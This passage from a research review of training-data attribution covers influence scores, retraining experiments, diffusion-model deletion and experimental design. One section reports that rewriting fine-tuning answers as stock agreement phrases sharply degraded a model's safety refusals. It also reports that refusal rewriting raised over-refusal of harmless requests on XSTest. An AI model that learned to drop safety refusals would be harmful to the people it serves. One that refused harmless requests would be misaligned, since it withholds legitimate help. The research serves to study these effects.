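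The behaviour was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some omit a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the user asks what dose of a drug to give it. Luo and colleagues tested their models on 1,800 questions from the benchmark and mainly measured abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

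They fine-tuned four open models with between one and seven billion parameters on 64,000 examples from the version of Tülu 3 that Ai2 prepared for OLMo 2. As a proxy for the behaviour, they used the average log-probability of a short abstaining answer to each of 300 target queries, none of which appear in the training or test data. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and took the top 1,600 (2.5%), which should strengthen abstention according to the scores, and the bottom 1,600, which should weaken it. In one top example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland and the assistant declines to give it. In one bottom example, the user asks whether two obscure pieces of music are similar and the assistant compares them confidently.

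After each change, Luo and colleagues retrained from the same base model with the same settings and data order, then measured the same behaviour, so only the change to the data varied. They also made the same changes to random sets of 1,600 examples.

### Changing the weights

Influence scores make a definite prediction about weights. Let $\alpha$ be the weight of the selected examples $S$, so that 1 leaves them unchanged, 0 deletes them and 2 doubles them. If $I(z)$ is the rate at which the proxy rises as $z$ gains weight, the predicted change is

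$$\Delta B\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha-1}{N}\sum_{z\in S} I(z).$$

The behaviour should increase linearly with $\alpha$ for the top examples and decrease linearly for the bottom examples. Deleting examples and doubling them should have equal and opposite effects.

Luo and colleagues found that deletion and doubling had weak effects across the four models. These effects changed during training and sometimes went in the wrong direction. For example, doubling the bottom examples or deleting the top ones could increase abstention. Trying other values of $\alpha$ or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples did not produce a consistent dose-response. In several cases, a larger dose moved abstention further in the wrong direction.

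Redundancy can explain weak effects but not reversed ones. In the linear model with 99 identical examples, giving each example weight $\alpha$ produces an output of $99\alpha/(99\alpha+1)$. Doubling the weights from 1 raises the output from 0.99 to only 0.995, and halving them lowers it to 0.98, while deleting all the examples lowers it to zero. The relationship is strongly nonlinear, but the output always increases with weight.

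Some reversals may be training noise, since Luo and colleagues plot confidence intervals only for the random sets. Others may come from the proxy. DeepSeek, another language model, wrote the target answers under instructions to use one short sentence and not mention the topic. An example could make such sentences more likely without affecting which questions the model declines. Measuring the proxy after retraining would test this. If the proxy changed as predicted but abstention did not, the proxy would be a poor measure of abstention. If the proxy did not change as predicted either, the influence estimate would be wrong. Luo and colleagues report only the behaviour, so their results don't distinguish these two explanations.

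### Rewriting the answers

Rewriting the same examples had much larger effects. To encourage abstention, Luo and colleagues replaced each answer with one of 80 stock refusals, such as a statement that the model cannot verify the question's premises. To discourage it, they used one of 20 stock phrases of agreement. The table shows abstention recall after they replaced the answers with refusals.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top examples rewritten | Bottom examples rewritten |
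|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting random examples raised recall by at most 5.5 percentage points. Rewriting the bottom examples raised it by 14 to 16 points in three of the four models, and rewriting the top examples raised it by 8 to 21 points in all four. The effect also grew with the number of examples rewritten, while reweighting showed no dose-response.

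Gemma3-4B is the exception. Rewriting its top examples had the largest effect in the table, but rewriting its bottom examples did only 1.9 points better than rewriting random ones, a difference that sampling error could explain. Luo and colleagues note that, for each of the other models, 12% to 15% of Gemma's bottom examples were among that model's top examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Gemma's ranking may therefore be partly reversed relative to the others, but an overlap of this size cannot fully explain the exception.

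Some of the higher recall came from models abstaining too often. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, fell in every model. For Qwen, rewriting the bottom examples lowered it from 75% to 64%. In all four models, the combined measure of precision and recall still improved more than it did with random rewriting.

Stock phrases of agreement also lowered abstention, again more in the selected examples than in random ones. This result is harder to interpret because the phrases, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request," don't answer anything. A model that learned to reply to unanswerable questions this way would no longer count as abstaining, but it would not have learned to make up answers.

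### Safety refusal

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests, using 300 harmful prompts as the target. This time they also published figures for deletion and doubling. The table shows the average score across their five tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks, where higher scores mean safer behaviour. The model trained on the original data scored 80.5.

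| Change | Top examples | Bottom examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight doubled | 78.6 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
| Deleted | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 84.9 | 81.8 | 79.7 |
| Rewritten as agreement | 45.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 |

Doubling the top-ranked examples lowered the safety score slightly, and deleting them lowered it less than deleting random examples did. Both results are the opposite of what was expected. All six reweighting results lie within three points of each other, so they give no sign that the ranking matters.

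The ranking matters less for rewriting here than it did for abstention. Replacing the answers in 1,600 random examples with agreement lowered the score by 26 points. Choosing the top examples added 9 points to the drop, and choosing the bottom ones added nothing. Most of the drop therefore came from the new answers, whichever examples received them. Writing refusals into the top examples raised the score by about 5 points more than writing them into random ones, but it also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 52% to 25%.

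### What rewriting adds

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can find examples with "intervention leverage" that reweighting does not reveal. They add that rewriting an example is not a larger version of the small weight change that a score describes, and that they use the scores only to decide where to intervene. But readers can easily mistake this leverage for evidence about the original training.

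Rewriting an example amounts to deleting it and adding a new one with the same question. Deletion alone did almost nothing, so the effect must come mainly from the new answers. If replacing the confident comparison of two pieces of music with a refusal makes a model abstain more, then the model can learn abstention from such a question, but the original answer may not have taught it to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the bottom examples tests whether the original answers had that effect, and it didn't reliably increase abstention.

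*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formula for a single training step that helps explain why rewriting has a much stronger effect. The formula separates the effect of one example on another into how similar the two are and how strongly the first pushes the model.

 

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland. For the first token of an answer, a step on question $x$ with answer $y$ changes the log-probabilities for another question $x'$ by

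$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\;\approx\;-\eta\,\mathcal A(x')\,\mathcal K(x',x)\,\mathcal G(x,y).$$

The matrix $\mathcal K$ measures how strongly a step on one question carries over to the other, and $\mathcal A$ converts the model's raw scores into log-probabilities. Neither depends on the training answer, which enters only through $\mathcal G=p-e_y$, the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the actual first token, as in the output-layer gradient for the trigger word. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* calls $\mathcal K$ the similarity and $\mathcal G$ the push.

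Deleting the example removes a push of $p-e_y$, and doubling its weight adds the same push again. Replacing the answer with $\tilde y$ changes the push by

$$(p-e_{\tilde y})-(p-e_y)=e_y-e_{\tilde y},$$

in which $p$ cancels. If the model already gives $y$ a probability of 0.99 and the rest to one other token, the push from the original answer has length 0.014, while the change due to rewriting has length 1.41. Rewriting is then a hundred times stronger, and it remains strong however well the model has learned the original answer.

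The formula also suggests why rewriting can work at both ends of the ranking. An influence score multiplies the push from the original answer by the link between the two questions, with the inverse curvature inserted into that link. A large positive or negative score is therefore more likely when the training question is closely linked to the target queries. Rewriting gives the examples at both ends the same kind of answer, so the original sign no longer matters. The bottom examples may have gained more in three models because their answers had to change more, whereas many top examples already declined.

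A calculation by Luo and colleagues fits this account. They held the finished model, the target gradient and the curvature fixed, and recomputed the scores with the new refusals in place of the original answers. Scores rose in every group, and the bottom examples' scores rose most and changed sign. The new score minus the old one is the local prediction for the effect of rewriting an example, so it would be a more natural basis than the original score for choosing which examples to rewrite.

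### Closeness to the test questions

If the main requirement is a strong link between the training questions and the target queries, a simple search for similar questions might work as well as influence scores. Random selection is an easy control to beat because most instruction data have nothing to do with unanswerable questions, and a refusal attached to a coding task probably teaches a model little about them.

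Several results point towards closeness. Examples from both ends of the ranking scored well above average on a measure of unanswerability taken from a model's internal activations. Rewriting helped most on questions with unknown answers or false premises, which make up most of the target queries. On questions with missing context, rewriting the selected examples was often less effective than rewriting random ones. Luo and colleagues also used OLMo2-1B's ranking to choose examples for the other three models. Rewriting those examples generally still worked much better than rewriting random ones, and sometimes better than using a model's own ranking. Such transfer is more likely if the ranking reflects a property of the questions than if it reflects the effects of one model's training.

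The datasets also share sources. Luo and colleagues drew their target queries from three collections, CoCoNot, SelfAware and KUQ, and AbstentionBench includes questions from CoCoNot and KUQ. Tülu 3's fine-tuning data contain about 11,000 CoCoNot prompts, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) does not list their removal among the changes made for OLMo 2's version. If they remain, a random 64,000 examples would include roughly 800 CoCoNot prompts, half as many as each selected set. A method could benefit from recognising the style of a collection even if no individual question appears twice.

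Luo and colleagues compared influence scores with seven other ways of choosing examples, but only on OLMo2-1B. When the new answers were refusals, TRAK, plain gradient alignment, cosine similarity, gradient size and training loss mostly did little better than random selection. Choosing difficult examples or examples with large gradients is therefore not enough, and the comparison suggests that the curvature correction helped. Ranking by the absolute value of the influence score worked about as well as ranking by the signed score, as one would expect if the strength of the link matters more than its direction.

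Luo and colleagues' closest control for similar questions was the activation measure. When the new answers were phrases of agreement, it had a stronger effect than influence scores early in training but a weaker one by the end. When the new answers were refusals, it did much worse. Luo and colleagues suggest that many of the examples selected with it already contained refusals, so there was little to change. If so, the comparison was unfair, and the activation measure might do much better if restricted to examples without refusals.

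None of their selectors ranks examples by how closely the question matches the 300 target queries. A fair test would include such a ranking, by wording or meaning, and compare selected sets that have the same number of original answers that already abstain. Another useful control would leave the original data unchanged and add 1,600 new unanswerable questions with refusals. If either worked as well as influence-guided rewriting, the influence scores would have identified suitable places to teach abstention, but a simpler method would have done so too.

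### Where reweighting did work

Three of the same researchers had found clear effects of reweighting in an earlier study, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026). They traced the training examples behind induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and then another "A", an induction head makes "B" more likely to come next. They used Pythia, a family of small models with public training records, and computed influence scores during the part of pretraining when these heads form.

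Deleting at most a tenth of the examples, chosen by influence, made the heads form later or weakened them in models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Repeating the chosen examples made the heads form sooner, while deleting or repeating random examples had little effect. Many of the chosen examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters.

Lowering and raising the weight of the examples both had causal effects, measured against matched random controls. This experiment differs from the abstention experiment in model size and the share of data changed, among other things. It also tracked a specific mechanism as it formed, and calculated influence using only that mechanism's parameters. A behaviour that spreads across many parts of a model can't be isolated to such a small set of parameters.

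When Chen and colleagues deleted or repeated the influential examples, they mainly changed when the heads formed. The heads eventually reached similar strength either way, so the rest of the data was enough to produce them. They still developed substantially in a run that ignored a random 95% of the examples.

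## Exact deletion of training images from image generators

Measuring what each training example contributes by retraining takes one new model per example, which is practical only for very small models. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) describes an image generator from which any training image, or everything by one artist, can be deleted without retraining. When the generator had trained on enough data, no single deletion changed its pictures much. Dai and Gifford conclude that such pictures often can't be attributed to any one image or artist.

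### Networks that see different halves of the data

A diffusion model makes a picture out of random noise. At each step, a neural network predicts the noise in the current image, and the program removes some of it. Dai and Gifford use an ensemble of networks, usually 22. They train each network separately on about half of the data and average the networks' predictions at every step.

A code determines which network sees what. Each unit of data, such as one image or all the images by one artist, gets a string of 0s and 1s with one digit per network. A network trains on the unit if its digit is 1. All the strings are different, but they contain the same number of 1s. Four networks with two 1s per string allow six units:

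| Unit | String | Networks that train on it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 |

To delete A, one switches off networks 1 and 2 and averages the other two. Neither of those was trained on A, but every other unit was used to train at least one of them. This works for any unit because any two different strings with the same number of 1s each have a 1 where the other has a 0. With 22 networks and eleven 1s in each string, there are 705,432 possible strings, more than enough to give every image in the largest dataset its own.

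Dai and Gifford then generate the picture again from the same noise, and with the same prompt if there is one. They do this for every unit and record the largest change, which they call the counterfactual radius. If $y$ is the original picture, $y_{-i}$ the picture without unit $i$, and $d$ a measure of distance between pictures, the radius is

$$R(y)=\max_i\, d(y,\,y_{-i}).$$

Gifford calls the method exact in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), and it is exact in that none of the remaining networks trained on the deleted unit. But the result differs from an ensemble trained without the unit from the start, which would have 22 networks instead of 11. Deletion also changes the balance among the other units. After A is deleted, both remaining networks have trained on F, but only one has trained on B. These side effects can change a picture even if the deleted unit had no influence on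 it, so a small radius is more informative than a large one.

### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles, each on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections, and computed the radius for 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble. The average radius shrank as an inverse power of the number of training images, a pattern they call attribution decay. On a logarithmic scale, dataset size explained 85% of the variation between ensembles when they compared pictures pixel by pixel, and 59% when they used OpenCLIP, a model that compares what images depict. The radius fell even though larger datasets usually contain more units, which gives more chances for one deletion to cause a large change by luck.

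Each unit was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, all the photographs of one person in six, and all the works by one artist in two. The result for artists therefore comes from comparing two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 works by 744 artists and the other on 50,000 works. The radius was much smaller for the larger collection, but the collections also differ in content, so size may not be the only reason.

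For example, one picture from the smaller collection's ensemble most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. The generated picture changed markedly when Dai and Gifford deleted Campin's works. A picture from the other ensemble most resembled *View of Castel Gandolfo* by Thomas Jones, and it stayed almost the same when they deleted all of Jones's works.

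One image is also a smaller share of a larger dataset. To check whether this explained the decay, Dai and Gifford divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 random units, so that each deletion always removed about a ninety-sixth of the data. The radius still fell as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images. They also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch on sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, one for each full set and one for each missing image. The radius fell with the larger set in these models too, so the ensemble design can't be the only cause.

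It may still account for part of the decay. A network trained on only 128 images will partly memorise them, so switching off half the networks can change a picture whichever image is the target. Networks trained on 80,000 images each probably produce more similar outputs. As this explanation predicts, the typical change after a deletion, not just the largest, shrank as the dataset grew. A large radius in a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that the picture depended on one particular image.

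In one test, Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits made only of black and white pixels. Fourteen of the ensemble's 3,731 pictures had a radius of exactly zero, meaning they did not change at all.

### Similarity compared with deletion

A common way to attribute a generated picture is to find the training image that it most resembles. Dai and Gifford tested this by deleting that image's unit and checking whether the new picture still resembled the deleted image most. If it did, the resemblance did not depend on training on that image. Deleting an unrelated unit can also change which image is nearest, so they define the false attribution rate as

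$$\frac{P(\text{nearest unit unchanged after its own deletion})}{P(\text{nearest unit unchanged after a random other deletion})}.$$

If these probabilities were 60% and 80%, for example, the rate would be 75%. The rate rose almost steadily with dataset size in two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on pictures of clothing.

This rate doesn't measure how often the most similar image is also the one whose deletion matters most. For each of 1,024 pictures from an ensemble trained on 384 images, an earlier version of the work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), compared the eight most similar training images with the eight whose deletion changed the picture most. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 pictures, compared with 159 expected by chance. The most similar image was therefore not the most influential for at least 73% of the pictures.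 With ordinary models retrained without each image, the lists overlapped for 283 pictures, so the minimum is 72%.

Dai and Gifford also estimated the effects of deletion by differentiating the picture with respect to each network's weight in the average and extrapolating linearly. The images selected this way overlapped with the most visually similar ones for 838 pictures, far more than with actual deletion. Someone judging the two methods by whether the selected images looked right would therefore have preferred the estimate. However, single images have small effects, so side effects and training noise may have scrambled the ranking from actual deletion.

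### Whether an unnecessary image can be responsible

In MIT's account, Dai argues that if the output stays the same without a piece of data, that piece didn't affect it. If this holds for each piece removed on its own, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. Dai and Gifford think this could matter in copyright cases, where a claimant usually has to show that the copier had access to the work. If the model would have produced the same picture without the claimant's work, producing it seems not to have required access to that work.

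The argument fails in cases of overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce an effect. Suppose two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, and either stone alone would have broken it. The window would still have broken if either stone were removed, so by Dai's reasoning neither stone affected it, although together they broke it.

A single training image is rarely enough to produce a picture, so training images are more like votes. If a motion passes by 60 votes to 40, no single vote was necessary or sufficient, but the motion passed because of the 60 votes in favor.

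Dai and Gifford cite a 1973 paper by the philosopher David Lewis for their definition of attribution. Lewis held that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. He rejected the converse, that every cause is necessary for its effect, but Dai's argument relies on it.

Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because the features that matter to a model are repeated throughout its training data, so the rest can make up for any missing part. If so, many of the pictures are overdetermined, meaning that more than one part of the data would have been enough to produce them. In an interview for *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai concedes that there would be no model if all the artworks were removed. He also finds it ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the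 output is".

Yavuz asks whether a model could produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* without training on any of Hockney's work. Dai calls this speculative but thinks it possible if other images, such as parodies, contain traces of the painting. Those parodies exist only because Hockney painted the original, so deleting the painting from a dataset doesn't show what the model would produce if he had never painted it.

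Dai and Gifford limit their main claim to single images, people and artists, and say it doesn't rule out attribution to larger groups. Their measurements are good evidence that most pictures from a large ensemble don't depend on any one image, person or artist. But as with any single deletion, an effect close to zero may be due to redundancy.

### Removing whole groups

Deleting a group of training images reveals redundancy if the group includes the images that can substitute for one another. In their earlier work, when Dai and Gifford deleted whole classes of digits or clothing, the ensemble generally produced the deleted class less often, as did models retrained without it.

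Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, developed a method for attributing individual pictures to such groups. For a generated picture $x$ and a group $k$, the score is

$$\ell(x;\theta)-\ell(x;\theta_{-k}),$$

where $\theta$ is the full model, $\theta_{-k}$ is the model trained without the group, and $\ell$ is a lower bound on the log-probability that a model gives to the picture. Dai and Gifford ask what the same noise would turn into after a deletion. GUDA asks how much less likely the original picture would become.

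GUDA briefly fine-tunes the full model instead of retraining for every group. In the version for object classes, part of this fine-tuning teaches the model to turn noisy versions of the group's images into similar images from the remaining data. The rest of the fine-tuning keeps the model's predictions for the remaining data unchanged. Murata and colleagues compared the results with models retrained without each group. The table shows how often each method's most influential group matched the one found by retraining.

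| Method | Ten object classes | 16 artistic styles |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 45.6% |
| Image similarity | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| DAS, a gradient method | 71.6% | not tested |
| TRAK | 11.8% | not tested |
| Chance | 10% | 6.3% |

For the object classes, GUDA took about two hours, compared with 208 for retraining and 35 for DAS. GUDA and DAS were nearly equally accurate, so GUDA's advantage over DAS is mainly speed. No method ranked the less influential groups well, and rank correlations with retraining stayed below 0.3.

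Group removal requires choosing the groups in advance, and the result depends on that choice. Dai and Gifford's artist units were also groups, but apparently too narrow to include the substitutes. Even with broad groups, if two styles can replace each other, deleting only one may have little effect. GUDA also assumes that each image belongs to only one group.

The test with artistic styles is also limited because the models retrained without a style, such as Cubism, all started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator that had probably already learned from Cubist paintings. The scores therefore apply only to the fine-tuning data, and Cubist works in the earlier training data may have contributed to the same picture.

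### Averaging over subsets

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid having to choose a single group to remove. They measure how much a unit adds to training sets of every size. If there are $n$ units and $v(S)$ is the behaviour of a model trained on the subset $S$, unit $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\;\underset{|S|=k,\;i\notin S}{\text{average}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

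The Shapley values of all units add up to the difference between training on everything and training on nothing. A unit that makes no difference to any subset gets zero, while a redundant one gets credit from the subsets that lack its substitutes. In the linear model with 99 identical examples, each has a value of 0.01, a hundred times its leave-one-out effect, and the values add up to the full 0.99.

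The division of credit depends on whether each image or each person counts as a unit. Suppose one of the 99 examples is a painter's original and the other 98 are another person's copies. The painter gets 0.01 and the copier 0.98 if each image is a unit, but 0.25 and 0.74 if each person is, even though the data and the model are the same. Shapley values are a way to share credit, and they don't show whether the picture would have existed without the painter.

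Shapley values also require a meaningful value for every subset, including tiny ones on which an image generator would produce nothing usable. These tiny subsets matter because the formula gives each subset size equal weight. The number of subsets doubles with each added unit, so an exact calculation for 744 artists is infeasible. Murata and colleagues cite a method by Lu and colleagues that reduces the computation by pruning and fine-tuning diffusion models. The method estimates each contributor's share in the model as a whole, not in a single picture.

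### Ordinary generators and language models

Dai and Gifford compared their ensembles with single diffusion models trained on the same data. Their scores on a standard measure of image quality rarely differed by much more than a factor of two, and the ensembles did relatively better with more data. *When Are Two Scores Better than One* also averaged diffusion models and found no consistent improvement in image quality. But similar quality doesn't show that the pictures from both kinds of model depend on the training data in the same way. An ordinary generator is a single network trained on every image, whereas about half of an ensemble's networks were trained without a given image and may dilute what the others memorised.

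The direct evidence for ordinary generators comes from models trained on at most 1,024 small images. Some commercial generators train on about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble was trained on. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that even generators trained on that many images produce near copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. A near copy could well depend on a single training image.

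Deletion may also have been incomplete for the artworks and some of the photographs. The earlier version explains that these ensembles worked on compressed images and used Stable Diffusion's component for compressing and restoring them, which may have been trained on some of the deleted images. For other ensembles trained on photographs of celebrities, Dai and Gifford built their own component using separate images.

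MIT describes attribution decay in language models as an open question. Dai and Gifford didn't test language models, but they expect the decay in other kinds of model because they think redundancy is a property of the dataset. It would probably still vary between outputs of the same language model, because thousands of documents can teach the tone of a polite refusal, while a private phone number may appear in only one.

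## Experiments that would support a causal claim

A causal claim about training data may concern one example, a selected set of examples, a feature that many examples share, or the general accuracy of an attribution method. No single experiment covers all four, so the table gives a suitable one for each.

| Claim | Intervention | Control | Measurement | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
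| This example changes the behaviour | Retrain without it | Retrain with it, using the same seeds | Behaviour, averaged over seeds | A narrow interval around zero |
| This set contributes to the behaviour | Retrain without the set, and add it to data that lack it | Remove or add an equal number of similar random examples | Behaviour on new prompts | Changes no larger than the control's |
| A shared feature produces the behaviour | Change the feature in every example and keep the rest | Make an equally large change to something else | Behaviour on new prompts | The same behaviour with and without the feature |
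| A method's scores predict the effects of retraining | Retrain on many random subsets | Score examples by gradient size, fluency or text similarity | Correlation between predicted and actual outputs | A correlation no better than the simple scores achieve |

Before training anything, researchers should decide what result would refute the causal claim, as Nautiyal did in the trigger-word experiment. If they wait until after training, they will usually be able to find some checkpoint or set of prompts that shows the change they hoped for.

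### One example

The direct test is to retrain the model with and without the example, over several seeds. One example's effect on a broad behaviour such as flattery will almost always be too small to detect, so the test works best with a narrow outcome, such as the probability of a rare name that appears in the example.

A result near zero refutes only the claim that the behaviour depended on this example while all the others were present. To test whether near copies masked the example's contribution, one can remove them from both arms and repeat the comparison. In the linear model with 99 identical examples, deleting one copy has about 5,000 times as much effect after the other 98 have been removed.

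Researchers can also test many examples at once by flipping a coin for each example before each training run to decide whether to include it. The effect of an example is then the average outcome of the runs that included it minus the average outcome of the runs that did not. Each run provides information about every example, but this method measures an example's effect when about half of the others are missing.

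### A selected set

Removing any large set of examples can change a model, so the effect of removing a high-scoring set means little without a control that removes the same number of random examples. If the high-scoring documents are unusually long, the control should also remove the same amount of text. Both models should train for the same number of steps.

Using random examples from the whole dataset as the control tests whether the selected examples matter more than arbitrary data, while using random examples on the same topic tests whether the score found anything that a topic label would have missed. Several random sets are better than one, because retraining with new seeds cannot reveal that a random set was unusual.

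Removal tests whether the remaining data are enough to produce the behaviour. Adding the set to data that lack it tests whether the set can produce the behaviour in that new setting, and here the control is to add random examples. The two tests can disagree:

| Does removing the set weaken the behaviour? | Does adding it produce the behaviour? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The set contributes, and the other data don't fully replace it |
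| No | Yes | The set can teach the behaviour, but the other data are enough without it |
| Yes | No | The set works only in combination with other examples |
| No | No | The high scores may reflect a confound |

Fifty of the 99 identical examples are in the second row. Removing them lowers the output from 0.99 to 0.98, while adding them to an empty dataset raises it from 0 to 0.98. Success with addition alone doesn't show how the original model learned the behaviour, because it may have learned it from other examples.

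Removing or adding the set in several steps gives a dose-response curve. A straight line suggests that the effects of the examples add up, while a curve that stays flat and then drops suggests redundancy. If the curve follows the one for random removal, the effect depends on the amount of data rather than the ranking. Rosser and Lee found this when they deleted data to weaken a model's habit of presenting both sides. Reversals in the curve are stronger evidence against a causal claim than curvature is, since redundancy can't explain them.

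When deleting training examples has no effect, the next step is to delete whole groups of possible substitutes, one group at a time. Researchers can group examples by near-duplicate text, subject, source or the model that wrote them. As a control, they can delete the same number of examples spread evenly over all groups. Substitutes may also come from an earlier stage of training, as they probably did for many of OLMo 3's habits, and then no change to the fine-tuning data will remove them. A group deletion that has no effect therefore rules out only the deleted group.

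All these experiments should also measure unrelated abilities, so that nobody mistakes a failed training run for a successful deletion.

### A shared feature

Deleting examples cannot isolate the effect of a feature that every example has. Reversing the labels in OLMo 3's preference data changed such a feature and kept the rest of the set-up fixed, but it did not separate the effect of who wrote the answers from the effects of their quality and length. Researchers could separate these with a factorial design of four datasets that share the same prompts and rejected answers, one for each combination of writer and length (short or long) of the chosen answers. If sycophancy varies with the writer at both lengths, length is not the explanation. If it varies with length but not with the writer, the writer matters in the original data only because one of them writes more.

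Rewriting answers to change one feature usually changes others too. A useful control is to paraphrase every answer with the same tool while keeping the feature. If training on the paraphrased answers weakens the behaviour as much as training on the answers without the feature, the rewriting itself is responsible.

### Simple rankings and real outcomes

Gradient size and fluency matched the targeted scores in the trigger-word experiment, so a retraining study should also remove the examples that rank highest on either measure alone, and those that a text search finds. If removing them weakens the behaviour just as much, the examples may still be causes, but comparing gradients did not help to find them.

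The final measurement should be of the behaviour itself. Goodfire, for instance, counted its retrained models' harmful responses to 120 held-out prompts. Measuring the proxy as well takes little extra work and shows whether a failed prediction comes from the proxy or from the score. The abstention experiments left that question open.

### How many training runs

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of its answers, and the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Researchers want to detect a drop of 2 points after removing a set, compared with removing a random one. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. The number of runs needed in each arm is

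$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 7.85\times 9}{4}\approx 36,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the drop. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. The whole comparison takes 72 training runs.

The required number of runs grows with the square of $\sigma/\delta$, so detecting a drop of 1 point would take about 142 runs per arm. With five runs per arm, the experiment would reliably detect only drops of about 6 points or more. Detecting the average effect of one of Paulo and colleagues' most influential examples, 0.004 points, would take almost nine million runs per arm.

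Part of the variation between runs comes from the limited number of answers. If each model gives 500 independent answers, sampling alone produces a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with the total of 3. Collecting 5,000 answers per model would reduce the number of runs needed per arm from 36 to about 21, and generating text usually takes much less compute than training. Collecting more answers would not reduce the variation that comes from training.

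Using the same seeds in both arms may also help. If the outcomes of paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, about 18 pairs are enough. But small changes in the data can make two runs diverge, so the correlation may be close to zero and has to be measured.

### Testing a method with the linear datamodeling score

A developer who plans to use an attribution method repeatedly may want to know how accurate it is in general. Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for this purpose. Researchers calculate it as follows:

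1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, each usually containing half of it.
2. Train $R$ models with different seeds on each subset, record their outputs for one query, and average them.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted and by actual output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
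5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other queries, using the same trained models, and average the correlations.

*dattri* (2024), which presents a software library for attribution, explains that the sum in step 3 is a good prediction only if the attribution method works. A perfect method would score 1, and a method that assigned random scores would average about 0.

Most of the compute goes to training $M\times R$ models. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used 64 subsets with three seeds each, or 192 models. The same models can be reused for many queries, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) averaged over as many as 2,000 queries.

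Too few seeds make every method look worse than it is. Vary and colleagues write the average output for a subset as the true expected output plus seed noise. The noise has nothing to do with the attribution scores, so it leaves their covariance with the output unchanged. But it adds to the variance of the output, which appears in the denominator of the correlation. The measured correlation is therefore

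$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+L/R}},$$

where $L$ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The table shows what a perfect method would score.

| Data and model | $L$ | One seed | Five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

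These figures use the median $L$ over queries and apply to ordinary correlation. For the rank correlation in the LDS, the two CIFAR-10 figures would be about 0.46 and 0.75. Noise is probably so much greater for CIFAR-10 because the image models start from random parameters, whereas each language model starts from a fixed pretrained checkpoint.

A score of 0.45 would thus be nearly perfect on CIFAR-10 with one seed but mediocre on QNLI. But training noise doesn't explain every low score. EK-FAC attributions averaged over ten models scored 0.464 on WikiText-2 with five seeds, far below the limit of 0.96. Most of that gap must come from errors in the attributions or from training examples whose effects aren't additive.

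### Cheaper and less biased estimates

Training more models on each subset reduces the noise but leaves fewer subsets for the same number of training runs. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise from the differences between models trained on the same subset and subtract its contribution from the variance. This needs only two seeds per subset, so they matched a five-seed evaluation with two to five times fewer runs. According to their error bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as many runs with plain averaging and four times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 seeds.

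Using few subsets causes a separate bias. On average, the rank correlation computed from $M$ subsets is

$$\frac{(M-2)\,\rho+3\tau}{M+1},$$

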